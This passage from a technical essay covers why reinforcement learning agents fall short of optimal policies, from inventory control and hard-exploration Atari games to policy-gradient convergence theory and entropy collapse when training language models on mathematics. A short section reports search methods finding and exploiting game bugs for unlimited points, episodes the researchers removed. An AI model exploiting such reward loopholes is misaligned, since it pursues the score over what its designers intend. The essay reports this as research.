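2. In each of them it tries every permitted order and simulates what follows if the shop then returns to its current policy. All the orders face the same sequence of customer demand.
3. It drops orders that are clearly worse and continues the simulations until one order remains or a limit is reached.
4. It trains a neural network to reproduce the winning orders, makes this network the current policy and starts again. Four rounds were enough.

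The shared demand in the second step makes the comparison much more precise. If X and Y are the simulated costs of two orders, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Suppose each cost has a standard deviation of 20. With separate demand sequences, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 800. Using the same sequence for both orders correlates their costs, because a run of heavy demand raises both. If the correlation is 0.99, the variance falls to 8, and DCL needs only a hundredth as many simulations to identify the better order.

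This works only if the program can return to the same state repeatedly and replay the same chance events. In the BRIDGE tasks, GORP relied on the ability to return to the same state. Neither is possible in a real shop, so DCL needs a good simulator. It also needs demand that does not depend on the shop's orders, because otherwise the replayed demand would be wrong.

The comparison does not show how much each ingredient contributes. DCL also differs from A3C in learning from fixed examples of good orders and in not using a second network to predict future costs, and van Jaarsveld mentions both as possible reasons for DCL's success. A3C was also not the newest algorithm, and Gijsbrechts and colleagues note that PPO is less sensitive to its settings. Even so, in *Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control*, the published version of the extended paper, Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2025)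 found no earlier deep reinforcement learning method that consistently beat the capped base-stock rule on lost sales.

### Computing the effect of an order directly

Some newer methods make even more use of what the designer knows about the problem. Once a simulator has fixed the sequence of demand, the total cost follows from the orders by simple arithmetic. A computer can therefore calculate how the total would change if the network's orders were slightly larger or smaller, and adjust the network accordingly. Policy gradient, by contrast, has to infer this effect from random trial orders.

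*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) tests a method of this kind, HDPO, on 24 versions of the problem in which customers wait. Delivery times run up to 20 periods, but the optimum is easy to compute because a base-stock policy is optimal. HDPO's average gap was 0.03%, and it reached a 1% gap in less than four minutes of training on average. When customers left instead of waiting, HDPO came within 1% of the optimum in under 70 seconds in all but one of the versions tested.

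Amazon researchers have applied the same approach to more realistic retail problems. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola et al., 2022) describes a simulator built from historical data, with uncertain delivery times and demand that is correlated from one period to the next. The method outperformed model-free reinforcement learning in simulation and in real deployments, but no one can compute the optimal policy for such a system, so the method's suboptimality gap is unknown. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Andaz et al., 2025) applies the approach to classical problems, including lost sales, perishable goods and dual sourcing.

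Deep reinforcement learning is not yet a dependable tool for companies, even though its gaps are small on the solvable versions of these problems. *AI in Inventory Management* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2025) describes its practical results in inventory control so far as mixed.

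## High rewards that trained agents never find

In some tasks an agent can act for thousands of steps without any reward, and its training data then contain nothing that separates a good action from a bad one. An agent that manages a shop's stock doesn't have this problem, because every order leads to some cost. The best-known tasks with such rare rewards are the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. DQN and its early successors played many other Atari games better than the usual human baseline but made almost no progress on these two. The largest later gains came from new ways of searching for rewards.

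### Sparse and deceptive rewards

If every episode so far has had a return of 0, PPO's value network soon predicts 0 as well. No action then does better or worse than predicted, so the update favors none of them. DQN similarly learns to estimate every Q-value as 0, so all actions look equally good. A larger network would not help, because a million episodes without a reward look the same whether the environment contains a distant reward or none at all.

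Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms of the problem in *Go-Explore*. A reward is sparse if the agent must complete a long, precise sequence of actions before it gets any feedback. A reward is deceptive if the feedback leads the agent away from the best behavior. Their example is a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster. Survivors are rare, so the reward for finding one is sparse. If the designers also penalize damage to the robot, the reward becomes deceptive. Early exploration leads to far more damage than rescues, so the robot learns to stay put.

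Rewards are sparse in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player guides an explorer through an underground temple and scores the first points by getting a key in the first room. Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). As a rough illustration, if half of the available actions were good enough at each decision, a random player would get the key once in 2^70 attempts, or about 10^21.

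Pitfall is deceptive as well as sparse. Its 255 rooms contain only 32 treasures, and many actions on the way cost a few points. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose each attempt to cross the jungle costs 10 points, and one attempt in 1,000 finds a treasure worth 2,000. Moving is then worth

2,000 / 1,000 − 10 = −8 points

on average, while standing still is worth 0, so the agent learns to stand still. An agent that knew the way would earn 1,990 points every time, and this is the suboptimality gap. The figure of −8 is perfectly correct for an agent that moves at random. Moving would pay off only if the agent found the treasure more than once in 200 attempts, and it can't become that good without practice.

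The penalty also makes longer training less useful. Without it, moving would earn 2 points on average, and an agent that kept trying would find the treasure about ten times in 10,000 attempts. But the penalty may lead the agent to stop trying after 50 attempts, when it has had only a 5% chance of finding the treasure. Further training then mostly adds episodes of standing still.

DQN's reward clipping makes this worse by turning the penalty into −1 and the treasure into +1, so a perfect crossing earns 0 in training, the same as standing still. In this example, an agent that stands still has no gap in training reward, even though its game score is 1,990 points below that of a perfect crossing.

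Real agents behave much like the hypothetical agent. Ecoffet and colleagues report that agents trained on Pitfall either stood still or moved back and forth near the start. Toromanoff and colleagues describe the same outcome in Tennis, where the agent avoids losing points by never serving.

### Novelty bonuses and Agent57

DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames (about 38 days) of play in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015). Ecoffet and colleagues list later algorithms of the same general kind that trained on up to 22 billion frames, but none scored above 2,500 or finished the first level. To finish that level, a player must visit at least 15 of its 24 rooms and collect three keys.

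The usual remedy was a novelty bonus, like those tested on Deep Sea. The agent trains on

game reward + β × novelty of the state,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) measures the novelty of a screen much as VBE measures that of an action, by how badly one network matches another with fixed random weights.

By 2019 the best agents with such bonuses averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than twice the usual human baseline of 4,753. None scored above 0 on Pitfall under random conditions without a human demonstration. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two reasons why the bonuses stopped working. The first is detachment. A bonus disappears as the agent collects it, so an agent that explores half of one maze and then switches to another may never return to the first, because the path back no longer carries a bonus. The second is derailment,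 in which the agent's own random actions keep it from getting back to a promising place. If the way there takes 100 exact actions and the agent acts randomly 5% of the time, only 0.6% of its attempts will be free of random actions (0.95^100).

Bonuses based on prediction error can also keep an agent focused on pure noise, which never becomes predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards progress in learning instead. Its agent reached a nontrivial score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. A third method, NGU (Never Give Up), got no reward in 50 million steps. That is weak evidence against NGU, because the researchers had to rebuild it themselves and its designers had trained it for far longer.

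NGU combines a bonus for states that are new within the current episode with one for states that are new across all of training. It also trains a family of policies, some that explore a lot and others that mainly collect game reward. *Agent57* (2020) added a controller that chooses among these policies during training according to how well they have been doing. The resulting agent was the first to beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set, though sometimes by a small margin. In Skiing, it scored −4,203 against the human −4,336.

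Agent57 needed about 100 billion frames, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous play. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, also object that it was tested under mostly deterministic conditions. The stricter standard uses sticky actions, which repeat moves at random so that a memorized sequence fails. Laidlaw and colleagues added the same random repeats to the BRIDGE tasks.

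### Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both detachment and derailment. The 2019 version works as follows:

1. It shrinks every screen to a gray image of 11 by 8 pixels. Screens that look the same at this resolution form one cell. An archive stores the best known route to each cell, the score on arrival and a saved copy of the game at that point.
2. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as cells that it has rarely visited.
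3. It returns to the cell by loading the saved game, so no random action can interfere on the way.
4. It explores from there with up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one. It adds new cells to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.
5. When the search is over, it trains a neural network to play well despite random disturbances. PPO starts near the end of a successful episode and practices until it matches the episode's score. The starting point then moves back a little, and this continues until the network can play from the beginning.

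The first four steps use no neural network. On Montezuma's Revenge, the search reached an average of 35 rooms during these steps. The trained network then averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for a human expert. On Pitfall, the same search found 22 rooms but no treasure, probably because many different situations in that game look almost identical.

The researchers also tried cells based on domain knowledge. For both games they used the explorer's coordinates and room number, and for Montezuma's Revenge they added the level and the keys collected. The final trained network still receives only the screen as input. With these cells, the search found all 255 rooms of Pitfall, and the trained network averaged 59,494 points.

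The 2021 version automatically adjusts the resolution of the shrunken images and did better on Pitfall. The next table compares its scores with those of other methods under sticky actions. The figures for RND and for MEME, the successor of Agent57, come from *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), which also introduced GowU, the method in the last row.

| Method | Loads saved games | Uses coordinates and rooms | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
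|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual human baseline | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| RND | no | no | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME | no | no | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| Go-Explore | yes | no | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore | no | yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Go-Explore | yes | yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| GowU | yes | no | 196,312 | 101,972 |

PPO is an ordinary training algorithm, and it learned to play both games well once it could start close to the rewards, so neither the network's capacity nor the learning rule can account for the scores near zero. An experiment in the 2021 paper with a simulated robot arm supports the same conclusion. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and PPO did not find a single reward in a billion frames. After Go-Explore had found successful episodes to train on, the arm succeeded in 99% of trials.

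Loading saved games is the most disputed part of the method. It reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold, but a robot in a real building can't return to an earlier moment. Toromanoff and colleagues insist on the same conditions in training and testing because they consider this closer to realistic tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most robots learn in a simulator first, but they concede that a search without randomness may find a lucky dash across a busy highway and prefer it to a bridge over it, although no policy could repeat the dash reliably.

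The version without saved games returns to a cell by following a trained policy. It scored about ten times as much as MEME on Montezuma's Revenge, so the archive is useful even without saved games. But this version also had the coordinates and room numbers, which MEME did not, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the archive and how much from that information.

GowU uses neither coordinates nor an archive of cells. It runs many copies of the game and takes random actions in each for a short stretch. When a copy fails, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the copy with the highest score or, if several tie, the one whose screen is most unfamiliar by RND's novelty measure. If all copies fail, the program returns them to earlier saved states and tries again. Without the novelty measure, the search failed on Montezuma's Revenge. After the search, PPO learns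 from the best episodes, as in Go-Explore.

Mhammedi and Cohan helped the search by counting the loss of a life as a failure and, in Pitfall, any loss of points too. They also switched off Pitfall's timer during the search, though not in the final test. Treating a penalty as a failure largely removes the deception, because a bad attempt ends and no longer makes moving in general look worse than standing still. Ecoffet and colleagues give Pitfall's maximum score as 112,000, so GowU's remaining gap is about 10,000 points, or 9%.

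Better search also found rewards that nobody had intended. The 2019 search finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those runs the best episode exploited a bug that lets the player stay in a treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. The researchers removed those episodes before training the network. Mhammedi and Cohan had to block another bug. A policy that maximized the game score would use such bugs, so most trained agents fall short of an optimum that their designers would not want them to reach.

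### Comparison with human world records

Toromanoff and colleagues also put the human world records on the usual normalized scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human with about two hours of practice. The median across games was about 4,400% for the records and 200% for Rainbow.

An obvious objection is that the record holders played for much longer than the agents. Toromanoff and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained Rainbow and an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, and calculated the median score as a percentage of the world record under different time limits:

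| Time limit | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% |

The 4.2% given earlier for Rainbow comes from its original, easier test conditions. Removing the limit on playing time hardly changes the median, so playing time explains very little of the shortfall in a typical game. It matters more in a few games that the agents can play almost forever. Removing the limit raised the number of games in which Rainbow beat the record from one to three.

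Another objection is that some of those games have no maximum score. In Atlantis the agent never dies, and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Montezuma's Revenge becomes similar for a good enough player, because the levels after the third are nearly identical. The human record is about 1.2 million points. Go-Explore with domain knowledge beat it within the standard time limit, and without a limit one agent frequently passed 40 million in about 58 hours of play. In such games, a percentage of the record measures endurance as much as skill, and the suboptimality gap has a fixed size only if the episode length is fixed.

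Toromanoff and colleagues cap scores from endless games at 200% of the record when they calculate a mean. Fan prefers a 30-minute limit on each game, partly because an agent can run in circles in games like Kangaroo without the game ever ending. A time limit makes agents easier to compare, but it makes some human records impossible to reach. The median is less sensitive to either choice.

Failing to find high rewards is only one cause of the shortfall. In Bowling, reward clipping makes a large bonus for a series of strikes worth the same as a single point, so the agent learns to knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, Rainbow collected the same bonus repeatedly and never went on to better ones.

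Agents have improved since then, but progress against the records is uneven. Fan counted at least 35 of 57 records that no leading agent had broken by 2021. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent called LBC that mixes several policies with different degrees of exploration. It broke 24 records within a billion frames, or about half a year of play.

LBC was still the strongest agent in an August 2025 comparison. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its mean as 76.67% of the records and notes that no agent had reached 80%. This mean caps every game at 200%, so it does not contradict the 125.92% that Fan reports for Agent57. Even with the cap, a game at twice the record can make up for one in which the agent scores nothing.

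Very high scores in a few games raise the mean of Dreamer, an agent that learns partly from imagined episodes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives that mean as 74% of the human records, or 38% when each game's score is capped. Dreamer scored 26,010 in Assault, three times the human record. In Bank Heist it scored 1,083, above the ordinary human player's 753 but only about 1% of the record of 82,058.

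In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado tested current agents on ten Atari games that are especially hard to explore or that reward actions only after a long delay. Their own agent, Wayfarer, learns skills that last many steps, such as crossing a room, and then chooses among these skills and single actions. It trained on 200 million frames and could not return to saved games. Its median score was 69% of the usual human baseline, which is itself far below the world records. Wayfarer did roughly as well as Dreamer and better than Rainbow.

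Wayfarer's results on Pitfall show that an agent can learn to explore a game and still score poorly. After a fifth of its training, it had skills for crossing a deadly puddle, jumping over holes and traveling underground, yet neither Wayfarer nor any other agent in the comparison achieved a positive score. In Private Eye, a detective game, a single skill led to a gun that the player needs for the case. Reaching the gun takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. Wayfarer had the best score of the agents on Private Eye but did not beat the human baseline.

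### Pretrained models in unfamiliar games

People playing Montezuma's Revenge know that ladders are for climbing, that a skull is probably dangerous and that a key may open a door, so they don't search at random. Toromanoff and colleagues list the lack of such knowledge as one reason agents fail. In River Raid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly longer. The agents don't discover the value of fuel and die quickly.

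A model pretrained on large amounts of text and images already has much of this knowledge, so it can favor sensible actions before it receives any reward. Returning to an earlier state can also be easier for a language model than for a robot. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that when the environment is just the text so far, a program only needs to restore that text.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests discovery in unfamiliar environments through turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*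 (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

Pretraining alone can't explain this rise, because the models that scored under 1% in March were pretrained too. The two setups differed by almost 30 points, so the result also depends heavily on the software around the model. Nobody has published a comparison of the same models with and without pretraining, which would be needed to measure how much pretraining contributed.

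The ARC-AGI-3 scores also measure something different from the Atari results. An Atari agent starts without knowledge and may practice one game for 200 million frames, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player works out a new game. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human reference. A player that scores 100% matches that reference but could still be suboptimal, for example if the game contained a shortcut that neither people nor models had found.

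## How training settles early on a worse policy

An agent can try the best action, collect the full reward for it and still end up preferring a worse one, because its own policy determines what data it learns from next. If a mediocre action does well early in training, the policy chooses it more often. Most of the new data then come from that action, and the agent rarely tries the others again. The policy can become nearly deterministic before the agent has learned better behavior, which researchers call premature convergence.

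### The feedback loop in a softmax policy

The loop is easiest to see in a bandit, a task with a single state in which the agent picks one action, gets a reward and starts again. The policy keeps a score θ(a) for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ(b) over all actions b).

Policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on the average reward, the sum of π(b) × r(b). If θ(a) rises by a small amount δ, then π(a) rises by δ × π(a) × (1 − π(a)), and the probability of every other action b falls by δ × π(a) × π(b). Adding up what these shifts do to the average reward gives the update:

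change in θ(a) = learning rate × π(a) × (r(a) − average reward).

The last factor raises the scores of actions that beat the average, but π(a) makes a rare action's score change slowly, however good the action is.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can take one of three routes and has already come to favor route B, which it takes 98% of the time for a reward of 0.9. It takes each of the other two routes 1% of the time, and one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. Its average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.892.

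| Route | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score (learning rate 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.108 | +0.00108 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.008 | +0.00784 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | −0.892 | −0.00892 |

Route A beats the average by much more than route B does, but B's score grows seven times as fast, so B pulls further ahead and A's probability falls. B is above average only because the useless route C lowers the average. B stays above average as long as C's probability is more than a ninth of A's. After that, B's score starts to fall, and A can slowly catch up.

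### Slow escape with exact gradients

A computer that knows every reward can calculate this update exactly, without trying any actions. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that a softmax policy trained this way always converges to the best action in a bandit. After t updates, the gap is at most a constant divided by (c² × t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If c is 0.01, dividing by c² makes the bound 10,000 times larger.

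In a simulation with three actions, the policy's starting probabilities strongly affected how long training took. The actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst action started with a probability of 0.94. When the best action started at 0.05 and the second best at 0.01, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

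The proof extends to tasks with many states if the policy has a separate score for every action in every state and training episodes have some chance of starting in each state. Even then, escaping the worse policy can take too long to be useful. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks in which exact updates need exponentially many steps, or more, just to bring the gap below a fixed level.

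### Committing to a worse action

A real agent tries one action at a time and learns nothing directly about the others. Whether it can get stuck forever depends on its update rule. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates and converges much faster when the gradients are exact. In a bandit, it changes the score of the chosen action by

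learning rate × (r(a) − b) / π(a),

where b is the baseline, the amount that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. If b is below every possible reward, any action becomes more probable whenever the agent chooses it, even the worst one. Chung and colleagues call such updates committal.

They tested this on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, in 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The policy settled on the zero-reward action in 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs as the learning rate increased. They also proved that, with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a positive chance of choosing the worse action forever.

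It may seem odd that an agent could avoid an action forever when its probability never quite reaches zero. What matters is how fast the probability falls. Suppose both actions start at 1/2 and the agent happens to choose the worse one. If the better action's probability halves after every such choice, the chance that the agent never picks it is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.29.

If the probability instead falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the agent does not take the better action in n choices is 1/(n + 1). This chance shrinks to zero as n grows, so the agent is certain to try the better action again eventually.

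Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general test. The test supposes that the agent samples the same action forever and measures how quickly the total probability of the other actions vanishes. If it vanishes faster than 1/t when the repeated action is a suboptimal one, the method isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. Plain softmax policy gradient passes, but natural policy gradient fails because the probability of the other actions vanishes exponentially fast. They also proved that, within a broad class of methods, one that always reaches the best action can't converge faster than 1/t, so faster methods sometimes converge to the wrong action.

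These proofs assume positive, noise-free rewards and an agent that learns only from its current policy. Researchers often describe PPO as an approximation of natural policy gradient, but PPO also uses clipping and a learned baseline, so the theorems don't show how often PPO gets stuck.

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether training settles on a worse policy. Chung and colleagues ran a test with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some of 15 runs settled on the 0.7 action with the baseline that minimizes noise, but none did with the policy's average reward as the baseline, even though it made the updates noisier. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later showed that such a baseline can guarantee convergence to the optimum when rewards contain no noise. Forcing the agent to keep trying every action often enough also leads it to the optimum.

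Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a multi-step task, a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was in the farthest room. With low baselines, the policy became deterministic sooner and often got stuck, and with the lowest baseline the agent reached no goal. Higher baselines led to better returns, though still below the optimum.

Plain softmax policy gradient can't get stuck forever on a worse action in a bandit. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved this for small learning rates, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. The update for a chosen action contains the factor 1 − π(a), so another success does very little to reinforce an action that is already almost certain to be chosen.

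But an agent can still stay stuck for a very long time. *Small steps no more* also reports simulations with four actions and ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all runs came close to the optimum. At 100, one run was still stuck at the end, and at 1,000, three were. A developer who stops training a stuck agent after a million steps gets a bad policy, even if the agent would eventually have escaped.

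### Entropy bonuses and the shape of the objective

The usual remedy is to reward the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Entropy measures this spread as minus the sum of π(a) × log π(a) over all actions. It is zero for a deterministic policy and about 1.39 for four equally likely actions. An entropy bonus adds τ times the entropy to the reward, which in effect raises the reward of each action by −τ × log π(a), so rarer actions get a larger increase.

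With τ = 0.1, the bonus reverses the trend in the vacuum cleaner example. Route A's score now rises by 0.0056, while B's falls by 0.0011 and C's by 0.0044. But the bonus also changes which policy is best. The cleaner would end up taking route A 73% of the time and B 27%, which leaves a permanent gap of about 0.027. Researchers therefore often reduce the bonus as training goes on.

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested an entropy bonus in a 5 by 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They computed the gradients exactly, so sampling noise could not affect the results. About 25% of the random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward without the bonus, but none did with a bonus that shrank during training.

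This doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem of Mei and colleagues, which sets no time limit and requires that episodes can start in any state. This agent always started in the same corner.

To see why the policies got stuck, Ahmed and colleagues changed a stuck policy's parameters slightly in many random directions. None of the changes improved the return. The objective was flat around both the good and bad solutions, and the policies on a straight line between them were worse than either. After they added the entropy bonus, many directions led to improvement. So the bonus helps by changing the shape of the objective as well as by making the agent try more actions. In larger tasks, it smoothed the objective only in some environments.

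### Gradient estimates in practice

The theory assumes that an update points in roughly the right direction, at least on average. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) checked this for PPO and its predecessor TRPO on simulated walking robots. These algorithms typically estimate each gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. The researchers compared such estimates with one based on ten million steps, which they treated as the true gradient.

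The gradient estimates matched the true gradient poorly, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The match was worst on the humanoid robot and got worse as training went on. The value network was also off by about 50% on one of the robots, even though it fitted its training targets well.

A further problem with PPO is that it maximizes a substitute for the return, because the substitute is easier to optimize from limited data. Early in training, steps that improved the substitute usually improved the return too. Later, such steps often lowered the return, and for PPO this remained true even with far more data. An agent can therefore stop short of a better policy even if a path to it exists.

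The agents kept improving despite all this. Even a poor baseline estimate was much better than none, since agents without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. These results mean that one can't use a convergence theorem to conclude that PPO's gap is small or that it is large.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Developers now use the same kind of training to improve language models at mathematics and programming. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each problem and gets 1 point for each correct one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If one way of solving a problem already produces most of the correct answers, it gets most of the reinforcement.

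In *EEPO* (2025), the entropy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell sharply within the first few training steps, despite an entropy bonus ten times the value recommended in earlier work. Accuracy kept rising on test problems similar to the training data but fell on a separate set of competition problems. The paper hypothesizes that the feedback loop caused both the entropy collapse and the poorer results on unfamiliar problems.

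Its remedy is to make the model temporarily forget its first answers. The model writes half of its answers, and if entropy is low, a single update to a copy of the model makes those answers less likely. The copy then writes the other half, and the original model learns from all of them. Here is how the methods compare on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% |
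| GRPO | 21.0% |
| GRPO with a larger entropy bonus | 23.9% |
| EEPO | 26.1% |

EEPO's lead over the larger bonus comes entirely from two small competition sets, where a few problems can change the score a lot. The larger bonus did slightly better on the other two sets. The evidence that more exploration helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for EEPO's way of increasing it.

### Problems with no correct answers

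If every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that group, just as an Atari agent learns nothing if it never encounters a reward. Such groups are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in a standard training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

They collected problems that this model had failed in all 128 attempts and tried the usual remedies. An entropy bonus made entropy grow out of control but didn't make more problems solvable. Loosening PPO's clip to let rare successes have a larger effect also raised entropy and didn't help. Random variation in single words rarely produces a correct proof, just as independent random moves rarely reach the corner of a large Deep Sea grid.

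When easier problems were added to its training, the model quickly improved on them but then made less progress on the hard problems than if it had trained on those alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which improving the model where it already earns rewards holds back its learning elsewhere. In an experiment with only two problems, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a related problem of similar difficulty did, a difference that less practice on the hard problem can't explain.

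Their own method, POPE, has the model continue from the beginning of a human-written solution. For each problem, they look for the shortest opening that leads to at least one success. The model then trains on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings. POPE resembles Go-Explore, which let PPO start close to the reward, but the model has to solve the test problems unaided. The next table gives the share of problems solved within one or 16 attempts. HMMT is a mathematics competition for school students.

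| Training | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
| Hard problems, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |

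Ordinary training also made considerable progress on the hard problems, so most of them can't have been completely out of reach. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 4% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, so after enough groups it will have a correct solution to learn from. Guidance helps most when easy problems would otherwise dominate the training.

A model trained simply to imitate the human solutions solved only 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt. With POPE, the model writes its own continuation of the opening it receives, and often goes back over that opening. When Qu and colleagues told it not to repeat or rephrase the opening, it solved more problems with an opening but fewer without one. They conclude that going over the opening helps the model connect the later steps to something it can reach by itself.

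### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another group of methods changes the objective so that committing early pays less. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its chance of at least one success in M attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

Raising p, the probability of a successful action, is equally valuable at any level when the agent has a single attempt. With two attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises with p at a rate of 2 × (1 − p), which is only 0.2 when p is 0.9, so the incentive to raise p further fades as p rises.

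Uncertainty about the rewards is a second reason to keep trying alternatives. Suppose exactly one of two actions gives a reward of 1, and the agent assigns a 75% probability to the first. With one attempt, it should always choose the first action. With two attempts, the best policy chooses the first action 75% of the time on each attempt, which raises the expected best result from 0.75 to about 0.81.

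*Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) presents RePPO, a version of PPO built on this principle. RePPO estimates the best of several attempts from predicted Q-values, so the agent never has to return to the same state. On four simplified Atari games, it scored higher than PPO with an entropy bonus. The best setting corresponded to between 1.2 and 1.4 attempts, since the formula also works for fractions.

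On Craftax, a large survival game, RePPO earned 11.9% of the maximum reward after a billion steps without an entropy bonus. PPO earned 9.3% without the bonus and 11.7% to 11.9% with it, depending on the type of value network. All of these agents missed at least 88% of the available reward.

For language models, the equivalent is to train on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. This can preserve variety on problems that the model sometimes solves. But Qu and colleagues found that higher values of k led to worse results on their hard problems. Taking the best of k answers doesn't help when all of them are wrong, and when one is correct, this objective gives some of the credit to the wrong answers in the same group.

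### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or mostly makes them more reliable at producing answers they could already find. Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 5%, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Its average success rate rises from 27.5% to 50% with one attempt per problem, but falls from about 98% to 50% with 64 attempts.

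Qu and colleagues cite several studies in which pass@k fell while the training reward rose. Their own table contains a mild case, in which adding 1,000 easy problems to a training set of hard ones raised the HMMT score for one attempt from 31.0% to 37.0% but lowered the score for 16 attempts from 63.8% to 60.1%. That drop is about one problem in 27, so it is weak evidence.

Qu and colleagues, however, cite work in which careful training design reduced the effect. In their own experiments, all four trained models in the table beat the original at 16 attempts, on both the hard set and HMMT. Those scores would have fallen if sharpening had merely traded rare successes for frequent ones.

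But 16 attempts are too few to show whether training produced a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so the problem could easily have entered the hard set. The original model would almost certainly have solved it within 2,000 attempts, but if training raises the success rate to 10%, the chance of success within 16 attempts rises from 3% to 81%, which looks like a new ability. The guided runs are even harder to interpret, because the human solutions supplied information that the model may not have had.

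Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly sharpens existing ones matters more for predicting where training will stop improving a model than for the model's suboptimality gap on a single attempt. Going from one success in 500 to one in ten closes part of that gap either way. But if training mainly sharpens existing abilities, the remaining failures will be concentrated on problems the model almost never solved before training, and more of the same training will do little to fix them.

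## Good episodes that the final policy does not reproduce

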